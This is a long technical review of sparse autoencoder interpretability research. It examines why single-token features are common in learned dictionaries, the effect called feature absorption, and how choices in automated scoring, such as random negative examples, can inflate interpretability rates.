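Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation for why there are so many of these features starts with the training data. An autoencoder trains on the activations at every position in a text, and each activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. Common short sequences therefore supply a huge number of similar examples. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, about 2,000 short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary one. Since the loss averages over examples, a feature that slightly improves the reconstruction of " of the" can reduce the loss more than one that greatly improves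 the reconstruction of a rare argument.

If this is right, common tokens should be reconstructed best. Dooms and Wilhelm found this at layers 5, 8 and 11, where a token's reconstruction error fell as its frequency rose. Common tokens also needed fewer active features. The relation with frequency was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because the most common pairs consist of common tokens.

But frequency can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues ranked tokens from most to least common and found that 66.5% of the strict single-token features in layer 0 were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, compared with 26.7% of other features. Only 5.7% of the strict single-token features were for the thousand most common tokens. If a dictionary allocated features in proportion to token frequency, the thousand most common tokens would have more features than those ranked between 1,000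 and 10,000.

Cho and colleagues suggest that rare tokens have to share features, while very common words such as "of" mean too little without context to get their own. The apostrophe features from 2023 fit this idea. Apostrophes are so common that the dictionary contained several features for them, each for a different context. On this account, more common tokens get more features, but beyond a certain point those features depend on context.

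Another reason is that a token's activations stay close to what they would be without context. Dooms and Wilhelm took about 38,000 passages of 128 tokens and compared the activations at the end of each with those the model produces for every token in its vocabulary when given that token alone. In more than 20% of cases, the closest match was the passage's own last token, or the same word with different capitals or spacing. This held at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When they used vectors adjusted by training instead of the raw activations, they could identify the last token of a passage in GPT-2 small 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10.

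This matters because the autoencoder's loss is a squared distance. If the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the vector of the last token, a suitable multiple of that vector accounts for $0.8^2$, or 64%, of their squared length. A single active lexical feature can therefore account for most of the squared length, which leaves only 36% for everything the context contributed.

Dooms and Wilhelm point out that replacing the activations with those of the last few tokens makes the model's predictions clearly worse, even though the distance between the two is small. The part of the activations that depends on context may make up little of their length and still have a large effect on the predictions. An autoencoder's loss doesn't capture this effect, because it measures only length.

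The loss also treats each position separately. A topic that runs through a whole paragraph is present at each token, but nothing in training rewards the autoencoder for representing it as the same topic throughout. Suppose a passage of 32 tokens has a topic component of strength 0.3 at every token, and each token adds its own component of strength 1. A penalty that removes everything below 0.4 will keep all 32 token components and remove the topic. Averaging the activations over the passage first leaves the topic at 0.3 but reduces each token's component to 1/32, or about 0.03, so the topic is about ten times as strong as any single token's component.

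*Beyond Token Scale* uses this change of order. Its passage-level autoencoders average over 32 to 512 tokens and then select the active features, whereas ordinary autoencoders select them at each token and average afterwards. Ordinary autoencoders therefore select features before averaging can make the stable part of a passage stand out.

### How a specific feature silences a general one

The penalty on activity has a further effect when one thing implies another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) give an example in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, with a general feature for tokens that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Since "lion" starts with L, one would expect both features to be active on it.

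Suppose the model represents the two facts along perpendicular directions of length 1, each present with strength 1. Two separate features add $2\lambda$ to the penalty. The autoencoder can instead point the "lion" feature along the sum of both directions. This sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a single feature of strength 1.41 reconstructs the activations just as well and adds only $1.41\lambda$. The general feature can then stay inactive on "lion". Designs that limit the number of active features encourage the same solution, because it uses one fewer. The general feature ends up meaning "starts with L, except lion". *SAEBench* (2025) gives the general form as "B except A".

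Chanin and colleagues first showed this in an artificial dataset with four known features. When all four appeared independently, an autoencoder recovered them perfectly. Then they changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of examples, appeared only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The autoencoder's unit for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, so it was active in only 20% of examples. The two unrelated features were unaffected. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation, so it isn't an accident of training.

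Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in a real model. An autoencoder at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature that is active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a lexical feature for "short" is active instead. The lexical feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the model's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But the lexical feature is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes about the same amount of "starts with S". Removing it strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. When they first took out the part of the feature that points towards "starts with S" and then repeated the removal, there was no significant effect, which shows that the lexical feature had taken over the first-letter information.

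Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, several hundred in all, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly replaces it. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved spelling information to a later token.

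Absorption moves content from general features to specific ones, leaving the general ones with gaps that nobody would predict from their descriptions. The specific feature, such as "lion", has to exist first, so absorption doesn't create lexical features from nothing. It is less certain how far this applies to meaning. The argument covers any case where one thing implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", but Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only for first letters. A feature like "starts with S" is about spelling, and a long enough list of tokens would predict it.

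### A theorem about sparsity

Ma and colleagues identify a way for the penalty to favour simple features without any such hierarchy. They consider activations that contain a fixed cue, for example the word "wait" in a text that reasons step by step, and a part that varies from one text to the next. In the notation used so far,

$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The varying part $g$ is a random mixture of $n$ further directions, all perpendicular to each other and to $v_1$. Its coordinates along these directions are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, so its expected squared length is 1. The total energy of the varying part, meaning the expected squared length of $bg$, is therefore $b^2$ for every $n$, and a larger $n$ only spreads that energy over more directions.

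Ma and colleagues then give the autoencoder a perfect dictionary with one feature for every direction, and ask which code $h$ minimises

$$\lVert x - W h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, each coordinate can be solved separately. The best code moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The coordinates of the varying part have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$, so as $n$ grows, more and more of them fall below the threshold. Measured in units of that typical size, the threshold is

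$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

and the theorem says that the expected energy recovered from the varying part is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}.$$

The table uses a penalty-to-signal ratio $\lambda/b$ of 0.2, which gives $u = 0.1\sqrt{n}$. It shows the bound as a share of $b^2$, together with the exact value from a formula in Ma and colleagues' proof.

| Dimensions of the varying part | $u$ | Bound on the share recovered | Exact share |
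|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

If the cue is as strong as the whole varying part ($a = b$), it keeps 90% of its strength, or 81% of its energy, in every row. So with 900 dimensions, the autoencoder reproduces the cue almost unchanged and discards nearly everything else, even though both parts had the same energy and the dictionary contained every direction needed.

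The model is deliberately simple, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of training. Its most important assumption is that the varying part has no structure. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few of many possible things are present at once, but under a normal distribution over 900 directions, a little of everything is always present. If reasoning came in a few hundred recurring types, a trained dictionary could give each type its own direction, and one strongly active feature would capture it. The theorem leaves out this possibility because it holds the dictionary fixed.

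The effect is also weaker for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active, as many recent ones do. Ma and colleagues prove a separate bound for these, which allows up to 60% of the varying energy to remain with 32 active features and 900 dimensions. A direct calculation gives about 22%, so most of the energy is still lost, but far more remains than the 0.04% in the table.

The theorem does not require the cue to be a word. "This text is in French" could also be a single stable direction, and the penalty would preserve it just as well. The theorem therefore explains why autoencoders favour whatever is simple and constant. It supports the claim about single words only to the extent that words are the simplest and most constant things in the activations, as the results on frequency and on the last token suggest.

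### Are lexical features an error?

One could reply that a model has to represent the current token, so an autoencoder that finds features for tokens has found something real in the model. There is good evidence for this. Cho and colleagues removed single-token features from the activations, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's score for that token as the next token. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder, the score fell significantly more than when they removed other features of similar strength.

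Removing a feature mostly has a small effect. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the token's score fell by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. If the scores of other tokens stay the same, these falls lower the token's odds by about 2% and 23%. Features for numbers mattered most, with 58% of them changing the score by more than 0.1, compared with 13% of those for ordinary nouns, which make up half the sample. With LlamaScope, other features compensated for nearly every removal, and the token kept roughly its old rank in 96 to 98% of cases. The model does use the information in a lexical feature, but that information is often stored elsewhere too.

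Lexical features can also be useful to researchers. A commenter under Dooms and Wilhelm's post argued that features with a known trigger make it easier to trace how a model reaches its output, because if a later feature reads from the direction for a token, researchers know what information that feature receives. In an earlier experiment, Dooms and Wilhelm removed the token directions from the encoder's input and found that context did not replace them. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is normally active on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in turn. Without the token directions, such features tended not to respond to these words directly, which made them harder to interpret.

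Lin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that autoencoders don't invent local features that the model lacks. They calculated nonlocality for both the model's activations and the features, and the two rose with depth in much the same way. If autoencoders did invent local features, we would expect nonlocality to be much lower for the features than for the activations.

So lexical features aren't errors in themselves. Absorption is an error, because a general feature fails to activate on a token even though the model has the general information there. The share of features that are lexical depends on the size of the dictionary, the strength of the penalty and the frequencies in the training text, none of which is a fact about how the model works. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave an autoencoder a stored vector for each token, fewer than 5% of its features responded strongly to any single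 token, although the language model was the same. If 40% of a dictionary's features are lexical, they get 40% of the weight in an interpretability rate, even though this doesn't show that 40% of what the model represents is about single words.

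## Whether lexical features raise the average score

The criticism that lexical features raise a dictionary's interpretability rate assumes that many features are lexical and that these score higher than the rest. If both are true, a dictionary can improve its rate just by having more features for single words. The counts in the previous section support the first assumption, at least for small models, but the second is harder to establish.

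### A composition effect or a measurement bias

Suppose that a share $p$ of a dictionary's features is lexical, with an average score of $s_L$, and that the rest average $s_R$. The average for the whole dictionary is

$$\bar{s} = p\,s_L + (1-p)\,s_R = s_R + p\,(s_L - s_R).$$

The last term is how much lexical features raise the average above the score of the other features. The two dictionaries in the table are invented.

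| Invented dictionary | Share lexical | Score of lexical features | Score of the rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| B | 20% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Lexical features add 0.18 to dictionary A's average and 0.03 to dictionary B's. B would be much better for studying features for concepts, but the averages don't show this. Because of this *composition effect*, the average is a poor guide to the features that researchers care about most, even if every score is correct.

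A *measurement bias* would be more serious. It would mean that abstract features score below their real clarity, which is how accurately a careful reader could predict a feature's activity from the best short description of it. A feature for sarcasm might follow one clear pattern and still score badly because the explainer missed the pattern or the scoring task doesn't suit it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this bias lowers the score of every non-lexical feature by 0.15. The average then falls by 0.12 for a dictionary with 20% lexical features, but by only 0.06 for one with 60%. The more lexical dictionary gains an advantage of 0.06 even if its abstract features are no clearer than the other's.

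Reporting separate scores for lexical and other features would remove the composition effect, but a biased test would still score abstract features too low. Any gap in score between the two groups produces a composition effect, whatever its cause, but showing that the test is biased requires a measure of clarity that doesn't come from the scoring task.

### Trained networks against random ones

Scoring dictionaries that contain little besides lexical features can show how high an average those features reach on their own. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model.

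| Version | Vectors for the tokens | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised, token vectors kept | trained | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Randomised throughout | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | Pythia's starting values | Pythia's starting values |
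| Control | new random numbers at every occurrence | trained |

They trained autoencoders on up to eight layers of the largest model and on more closely spaced layers of the smaller ones, using 100 million tokens of web text. They then drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and was also used for the fuzzing test. The score was AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5.

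In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Small samples are unlikely to explain the overlap. Scores for the trained features that Heap and colleagues list individually have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an average over 100 features should be accurate to within roughly 0.02, which is precise enough to show a large advantage for the trained network.

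The result also held across several changes to the autoencoders. For the 160-million-parameter model, Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the width of the activations and allowed either 16 or 32 active features. For two of the models, they used ten times as much training text. The most informative change was a very small autoencoder for the 1-billion-parameter model, with a dictionary only twice as wide as the activations and four active features. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard one, but its interpretability scores were similar.

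Heap and colleagues report that the scores in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work on a one-layer model did separate the trained network from a random one quite well. This agrees with their own results for small models, where the randomised versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low. The gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew.

It isn't clear why model size should matter. Heap and colleagues speculate that larger models' larger dictionaries contain more specific features, which are easier to recognise. But changing the dictionary size for a given model made little difference in their checks, which is evidence against this explanation. The finding on one-layer models therefore remains an exception, and the claim that scores can't distinguish trained from random networks should be limited to the larger models.

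Chess is a more informative exception. Heap and colleagues discuss an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models. In ordinary text, many useful concepts have their own words, and most words are rare, so a random network that preserves the words will also preserve something that people can describe. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, has no token of its own in the record of a game. A network has to work it out from the positions of several pieces, and a random network can't do that. If this explanation is right, random networks score well on text because many of the features that count as interpretable track words.

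### Why a random network gives features that people can describe

If "small" always enters a random network as the same vector, the network's activations on that word will usually be similar, even though the network has learned nothing. The autoencoder can then give the word its own direction.

Heap and colleagues express this with a simple model. Let $z$ be a long list of things that may be present in the input, nearly all of them absent at any moment. The matrix $D$ assigns a direction to each, so the network's input is

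$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The same sparse list $z$ describes the result, but the directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$. An autoencoder can learn either set of directions, so a random layer can pass on the sparse structure of language without adding anything of its own.

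This argument leaves out the non-linear steps in real networks. To test their effect, Heap and colleagues created artificial data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and normally distributed data with no sparse structure. They passed both through a small random network with a ReLU. Before this step, an autoencoder needed far fewer active features to represent the structured data than the unstructured data at the same accuracy. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, because the random network had made even the unstructured data look sparse. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through such a network.

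So random networks may create apparent structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result. The control is evidence for preservation, at least as an explanation of the scores. Its network can also make its input sparser, and the autoencoder still finds features in it. But no token has a stable vector, so these features don't correspond to anything that recurs in the text, and the explainer can't describe them. One description from layer 0 of the control, which scored 0.497, lists "articles, conjunctions, prepositions, nouns, and adjectives" and ends with the remark that no pattern stands out. A stable link to the words is apparently enough for a high score, but sparse activity alone is not.

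### Entropy against score

If the randomised networks offer the autoencoder little except words, their features should be active on few tokens. Heap and colleagues did find that token distribution entropy, which is lower for features active on fewer tokens, tended to be lower in the randomised networks than in either the trained network or the control. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network but not in the randomised ones, as one would expect if the randomised layers pass words along without combining them into anything more abstract. Entropy therefore differed between networks that had the same average scores.

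The most direct evidence on whether lexical features score higher is a plot of entropy against score for every sampled feature, made for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the randomised networks, the correlation was negative, so descriptions tended to predict a feature less well when its tokens were more varied. The correlation was also negative in the trained network, but weaker, because some features had both high entropy and high scores. In the control, entropy and score were unrelated.

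Heap and colleagues list two randomly chosen features from each of eight layers of the trained network, which gives a rough idea of the gap. The listed entropies seem to be rescaled, since control features, which are active on all sorts of tokens, have values of only about 0.5. Seven of the sixteen trained features have entropies below 0.25, and their scores average 0.93. The other nine have entropies above 0.4 and average 0.80, though individual cases vary.

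| Layer | What the feature's strongest examples share | Entropy | Fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the word "black" | 0.10 | 0.993 |
| 16 | numbers in postal addresses | 0.41 | 0.957 |
| 20 | names of women in film and television | 0.64 | 0.900 |
| 28 | the company name "Procter & Gamble" | 0.42 | 0.713 |

The gap of 0.13 fits the premise, but it comes from sixteen features, and depth confounds it. All seven low-entropy features are from layers 0 to 12, and eight of the nine high-entropy ones are from layers 16 to 28. Features in late layers might score lower for some reason other than their entropy.

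The features for addresses and names have both high entropy and high scores, so wide-ranging features can score well. But a high score doesn't guarantee a precise description. The description of the names feature mentions only parts of surnames, although all five examples shown are women who act or make films. The Procter & Gamble feature also challenges the premise, because it shows that a lexical feature can score low when its description is bad. It responds to a fixed name that a person would recognise immediately, but the explainer described it as "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words". It also shows that high entropy can come from a single name that the model processes in several pieces.

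If lexical features score much higher than others, the randomised networks should have scored higher than the trained one, because their features are more lexical. With the invented scores above, a dictionary of only lexical features would average 0.95, well above 0.83. But Heap and colleagues found roughly equal averages, and in the smallest model the randomised versions scored lower. So the typical lexical feature must score lower in a random network than in a trained one, unless the gap between lexical and other features is very small.

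The individual examples support this. One feature of a randomised network has the word "blind" in all five examples, but its description is about nouns from medicine, commerce and everyday life, and it scores 0.665. Another responds to "scar" in "Oscar", "Escarrer" and "scarred" and scores 0.620. The description of a third combines imported goods with the letter "u" used as a word. Nothing in a random network places related words close together, so a feature that is strongest on one word may be weakly active on unrelated ones. In a trained network, the words that weakly activate a feature are more likely to be related to its main word, so a single description can cover them all. If so, the experiment understates how well lexical features score in trained networks.

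### Random dictionaries on trained networks

More recently, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Working mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they kept part of each autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. In the *frozen decoder* version, every feature's decoder direction stayed random. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more. In the *frozen encoder* version, the weights that determine what a feature responds to stayed random, and training adjusted only the activation threshold and the decoder.

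For 200 features from each autoencoder, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly. A second copy of the model then used that description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature, when half of them did. For one common autoencoder design, accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores are not sufficient evidence that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

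The soft-frozen result is weak support for this conclusion because the detection task doesn't use the decoder. It tests when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn in both frozen-decoder versions. The soft-frozen decoder could also learn a good deal, even though it is meant to be a baseline that stays close to random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to a given concept, so training could raise that similarity from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

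The frozen encoder, the version that randomises what the task measures, did far worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues had earlier tested an untrained autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B. Its median fuzzing accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained autoencoder and 0.51 for random descriptions. Explanation scores can therefore be used to distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, provided that both are applied to the same trained network.

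That 30% still needs an explanation, and the features involved don't all look lexical. Korznikov and colleagues found that some of the best features of the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder versions had descriptions concerning future events and deadlines, measurements and quantities, and kindness and other good traits. Their language model was trained, and trained models tend to give words with similar meanings similar activations, so a random direction with a high enough threshold may pick out a group of related words. Heap and colleagues' fully randomised networks had no such groups. Abstract-looking features in a random dictionary may therefore reflect what the language model has learned, with little contribution from the autoencoder. They may also just be lists of words with a common theme, and a detection score doesn't distinguish the two possibilities.

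In a separate experiment with artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues tested which features autoencoders miss. They mixed 3,200 known features, some of which occurred thousands of times as often as others, and trained four designs of autoencoder on the result. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. An interpretability rate averages only over the features that the autoencoder found. If frequent features are also easier to describe, as those for common words probably are, the rate will be high partly because the autoencoder missed the difficult ones.

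### Scores by layer

Lexical features are most common in the earliest layers, so if they raise the average score, scores should be highest there. But when Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 features per layer of Gemma 2 9B with fuzzing and detection, the earliest layers had the lowest scores. Scores stayed constant after the first few layers.

Some of the example layer-0 features have vague descriptions. One begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" and scores 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. Another, for "various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scores 0.70 and 0.57. By contrast, a layer-0 feature for adjectives such as "experienced", "skilled" and "knowledgeable" scores 0.88 and 0.83. So the early layers contain some features that are easy to describe and others that the explainer could describe only vaguely.

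Heap and colleagues found a different pattern in Pythia. Scores fell with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, as expected if deeper features are more abstract and abstract features score lower, but didn't fall overall in the model with a billion. Even the fall is ambiguous evidence, because it seems to have occurred in the randomised networks too, where entropy didn't rise with depth. Something other than increasing abstraction must have lowered the scores there.

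An undertrained autoencoder for the 1-billion-parameter model gives clearer support for the idea that early features are easy. Heap and colleagues trained it on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion. It scored only slightly lower than the fully trained one in the earliest layers, but its scores dropped sharply in deeper layers. An autoencoder apparently needs very little training to find describable features near the input.

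How the two groups chose their examples may explain part of the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues took equal numbers of examples from each tenth of a feature's range of activity. A feature that is strongly active on one word may be weakly active on many others, and these weak cases make up much of the test. Heap and colleagues say they based their descriptions on the strongest examples, where a lexical feature looks cleanest. The models and scores also differ, so this is only a guess.

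A comparison between layers can't show whether lexical features score higher than others from the same layer, which is the question that matters for a dictionary's average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the features in an early layer are lexical and average 0.72, while the rest average 0.60. In a later layer, 30% are lexical and average 0.85, while the rest average 0.74. Lexical features score higher within each layer, but the early layer averages 0.68 and the later one 0.77. Paulo and colleagues' result therefore rules out only the idea that a layer's score simply follows its share of lexical features.

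Dictionary size gives a similarly indirect hint. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing accuracy of 0.76 with 131,000 features per layer and 0.73 with 16,000. Larger dictionaries hold more specific lexical features, so part of this gain could come from a change in the mix of features. If we treat the medians as averages, this change would explain the whole gain if, for example, the lexical share rose by 20 percentage points and lexical features scored 0.15 higher than the others. Both figures are possible, but nobody has measured them for these dictionaries.

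### Ratings of low-level and high-level features

A study that both sorted features by type and scored them could answer the question directly. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close. Its autoencoder, RouteSAE, reads several layers of the small model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For each input, a small network called the router chooses which layer's activations to pass on, so one dictionary can hold features from early and late layers.

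To evaluate RouteSAE, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 100 features from each of several autoencoders. GPT-4o labelled each feature as low-level (about the senses of particular words), high-level (about a longer pattern) or undiscernible. It also rated how consistently each feature followed its pattern, on the 1-to-5 scale Anthropic had used for activation consistency. RouteSAE averaged above 4.4. The average for a standard autoencoder that reads one layer fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as the number of active features rose from 48 to 72.

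Shi and colleagues don't break the ratings down by category, so we can't tell from their averages whether low-level features scored higher. They print three low-level and three high-level features from RouteSAE.

| Category | Features |
|---|---|
| Low-level | "flourish" and "thrive"; job and university applications; "in" and "within" |
| High-level | enumeration; dates; comparisons such as "just as … as" |

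According to GPT-4o's explanations, no example deviates from the pattern for any of the six features, which is the rubric's condition for a 5. These scores don't suggest a gap between lexical features and others, but the six were selected for display, and they can't reveal a difference because they all get full marks.

The categories also correspond only loosely to the distinction between lexical and abstract features. The feature for dates is contextual, since it responds to things like the "1" in "January 1", but a short sequence of tokens could predict much of its activity. GPT-4o describes the feature for enumeration as active on words such as "each", "neither" and "both". But in the three contexts printed for it, the active words are "next", "on" and "onto", all in phrases about moving to another topic. Its rating of perfect consistency may therefore be partly due to generous scoring.

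The selection of features limits the comparison further. Shi and colleagues kept only activity above a threshold, then at most two contexts for each distinct token, and dropped every feature left with fewer than four contexts. As described, this removes any feature that is active on only one token, because it can have at most two contexts. GPT-4o therefore never rated the most purely lexical features, so they can't account for RouteSAE's high average, and the ratings don't show how they would have scored.

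When Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, fewer features remained and the average rating rose. The gain didn't come only from dropping features, because a higher threshold also removes weak activity from the features that remain. But the interpretability rate still depends on where the researchers set the threshold, as well as on what the autoencoder learned.

### Evidence of bias

None of the results so far shows that abstract features are scored too low. In Heap and colleagues' plot, a feature with high entropy and a low score may represent a clear concept but have a bad description, or it may follow no pattern anyone could describe. Telling these cases apart requires a way to recognise clear features that the usual tests score low.

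Paulo and colleagues looked at what features do to a model's output. They had Gemma 2 9B continue a text by up to eight tokens, with and without an increase in a feature's activity. A scorer should give a good description of the feature's effect a higher probability after reading the altered continuation than after reading the normal one. The *intervention score* is the size of this difference. For example, one feature at layer 32 makes the model produce words related to reputation. But the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6, not far above guessing.

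Across the features tested at this layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that scored low on fuzzing were, on average, somewhat easier to explain by their effects. This is fairly good evidence that a low explanation score doesn't mean a feature is unclear. Paulo and colleagues didn't sort the features by kind, so the result isn't evidence that abstract features as a group score too low. Intervention scores are also on a different scale from fuzzing scores, so we can't use them to work out how many points a feature such as the one for reputation has lost.

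Automated scores agree reasonably well with human ratings of descriptions, but this doesn't rule out a bias towards single-word features. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, in 700 contexts altogether, by how well each description fitted the text and its active tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, the raters were judging the descriptions that the explainer had written. If the explainer describes a clear concept as "various nouns", the description will get low marks from both people and the automated scoring, even though the feature is clear.

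## What the scoring tasks reward and penalise

Conversely, a wrong description can get a high score if the test contains no examples that expose the mistake. Whether the test exposes it depends on choices such as where the inactive examples come from and how much text the scorer sees, which papers often leave to an appendix.

### Random negatives and the word "stop"

EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". An explainer could describe this feature too broadly, as "the word *stop*", or too narrowly, as "*stop* after *don't*".

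Let $R$ be the share of active examples that a description fits, and $q$ the share of inactive examples that it wrongly fits. A scorer that applies the description without mistakes has a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{R + (1 - q)}{2}.$$

The broad description fits every active excerpt, so $R = 1$. To estimate $q$, suppose that one token in 10,000 is "stop" and that one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't". A random excerpt of 32 tokens then has about a 0.3% chance of containing "stop" without activating the feature, which gives a score of 0.999. Paulo and colleagues used 100 random inactive excerpts per feature. In about three out of four such tests, none of the 100 would contain "stop", and the broad description would get a perfect score, even though it would be wrong for nine out of ten occurrences of the word in ordinary text.

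The table compares three descriptions, assuming that half of the active examples have "don't" and half "won't".

| Inactive examples | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.999 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Half contain "stop" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All contain "stop" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

With random negatives, the broad description scores much higher than the narrow one and almost as high as the correct one. When every negative contains "stop", the broad description does no better than guessing.

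The original version of fuzzing misses the same error. The inactive tokens it marks are hardly ever another "stop", so the broad description leads to the right answer. EleutherAI points out that simulation has the same problem. For a feature that rarely activates and always does so with equal strength, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of $R$ and the precision, which is the share of predicted activations that are real. On ordinary text, the broad description has a precision of 0.1 and would score about 0.32. But the usual test set mixes the strongest texts with random ones, which almost never contain "stop", so the precision and the score are both close to 1.

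The argument depends on the word being rare. If a word makes up 1% of all tokens, about 28% of random 32-token excerpts contain it, and a description that leaves out the context can score as low as 0.86. If the word makes up 5%, the score can fall to 0.60. Random negatives can therefore reveal missing context for words like "is" and "the", but not for most of the vocabulary.

Random negatives raise the scores of contextual features whose descriptions only name a word. A feature that is active on every "stop" doesn't benefit, because its simple description is correct and would score 1 in every row of the table. A high interpretability rate may therefore mean that naming a word is enough to pass the test, even for features that respond to the word only in some contexts. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only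 in a specific context, and expect the problem to grow as features become more specific.

Even people who label features by hand often leave out the context. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled, and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 features, and the experts' notes on some of these add conditions such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". Ten features in one layer share the label "she". They could be near-duplicates, but it seems more likely that they differ in context, like the apostrophe features described earlier. Features in different layers may both track plural nouns, in which case the same label is right for both, so McCann goes too far in treating all shared labels as a problem.

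### Negatives taken from similar texts

The obvious remedy is to use inactive examples that resemble the active ones, as *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) did with sentences. These inactive sentences refuted descriptions more effectively, and the paper concludes that existing methods tend to produce descriptions that are too broad. It also tracks how feature complexity changes across layers, which is close to a breakdown by kind of feature, though every layer contains a mixture of kinds.

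*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested people with pairs of texts that had similar meanings. One text strongly activated a feature and the other didn't activate it at all, and people were asked to choose the text that fitted a description of the feature. They chose better when the description came from the paper's own explainer. But the test compared methods of writing descriptions, not kinds of features.

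Another source of hard negatives is text that activates a similar feature. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, using features whose decoder directions were close to each other. Paulo and colleagues later wrote that a significant fraction of descriptions couldn't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. But EleutherAI had kept the results in an appendix, because its method didn't fully account for similar features being active together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by requiring that the tested feature be inactive. It uses up to 50 of these examples for a hard score and 50 random ones for an easy score. It groups features by how much removing them damages the model, which doesn't separate lexical from abstract features.

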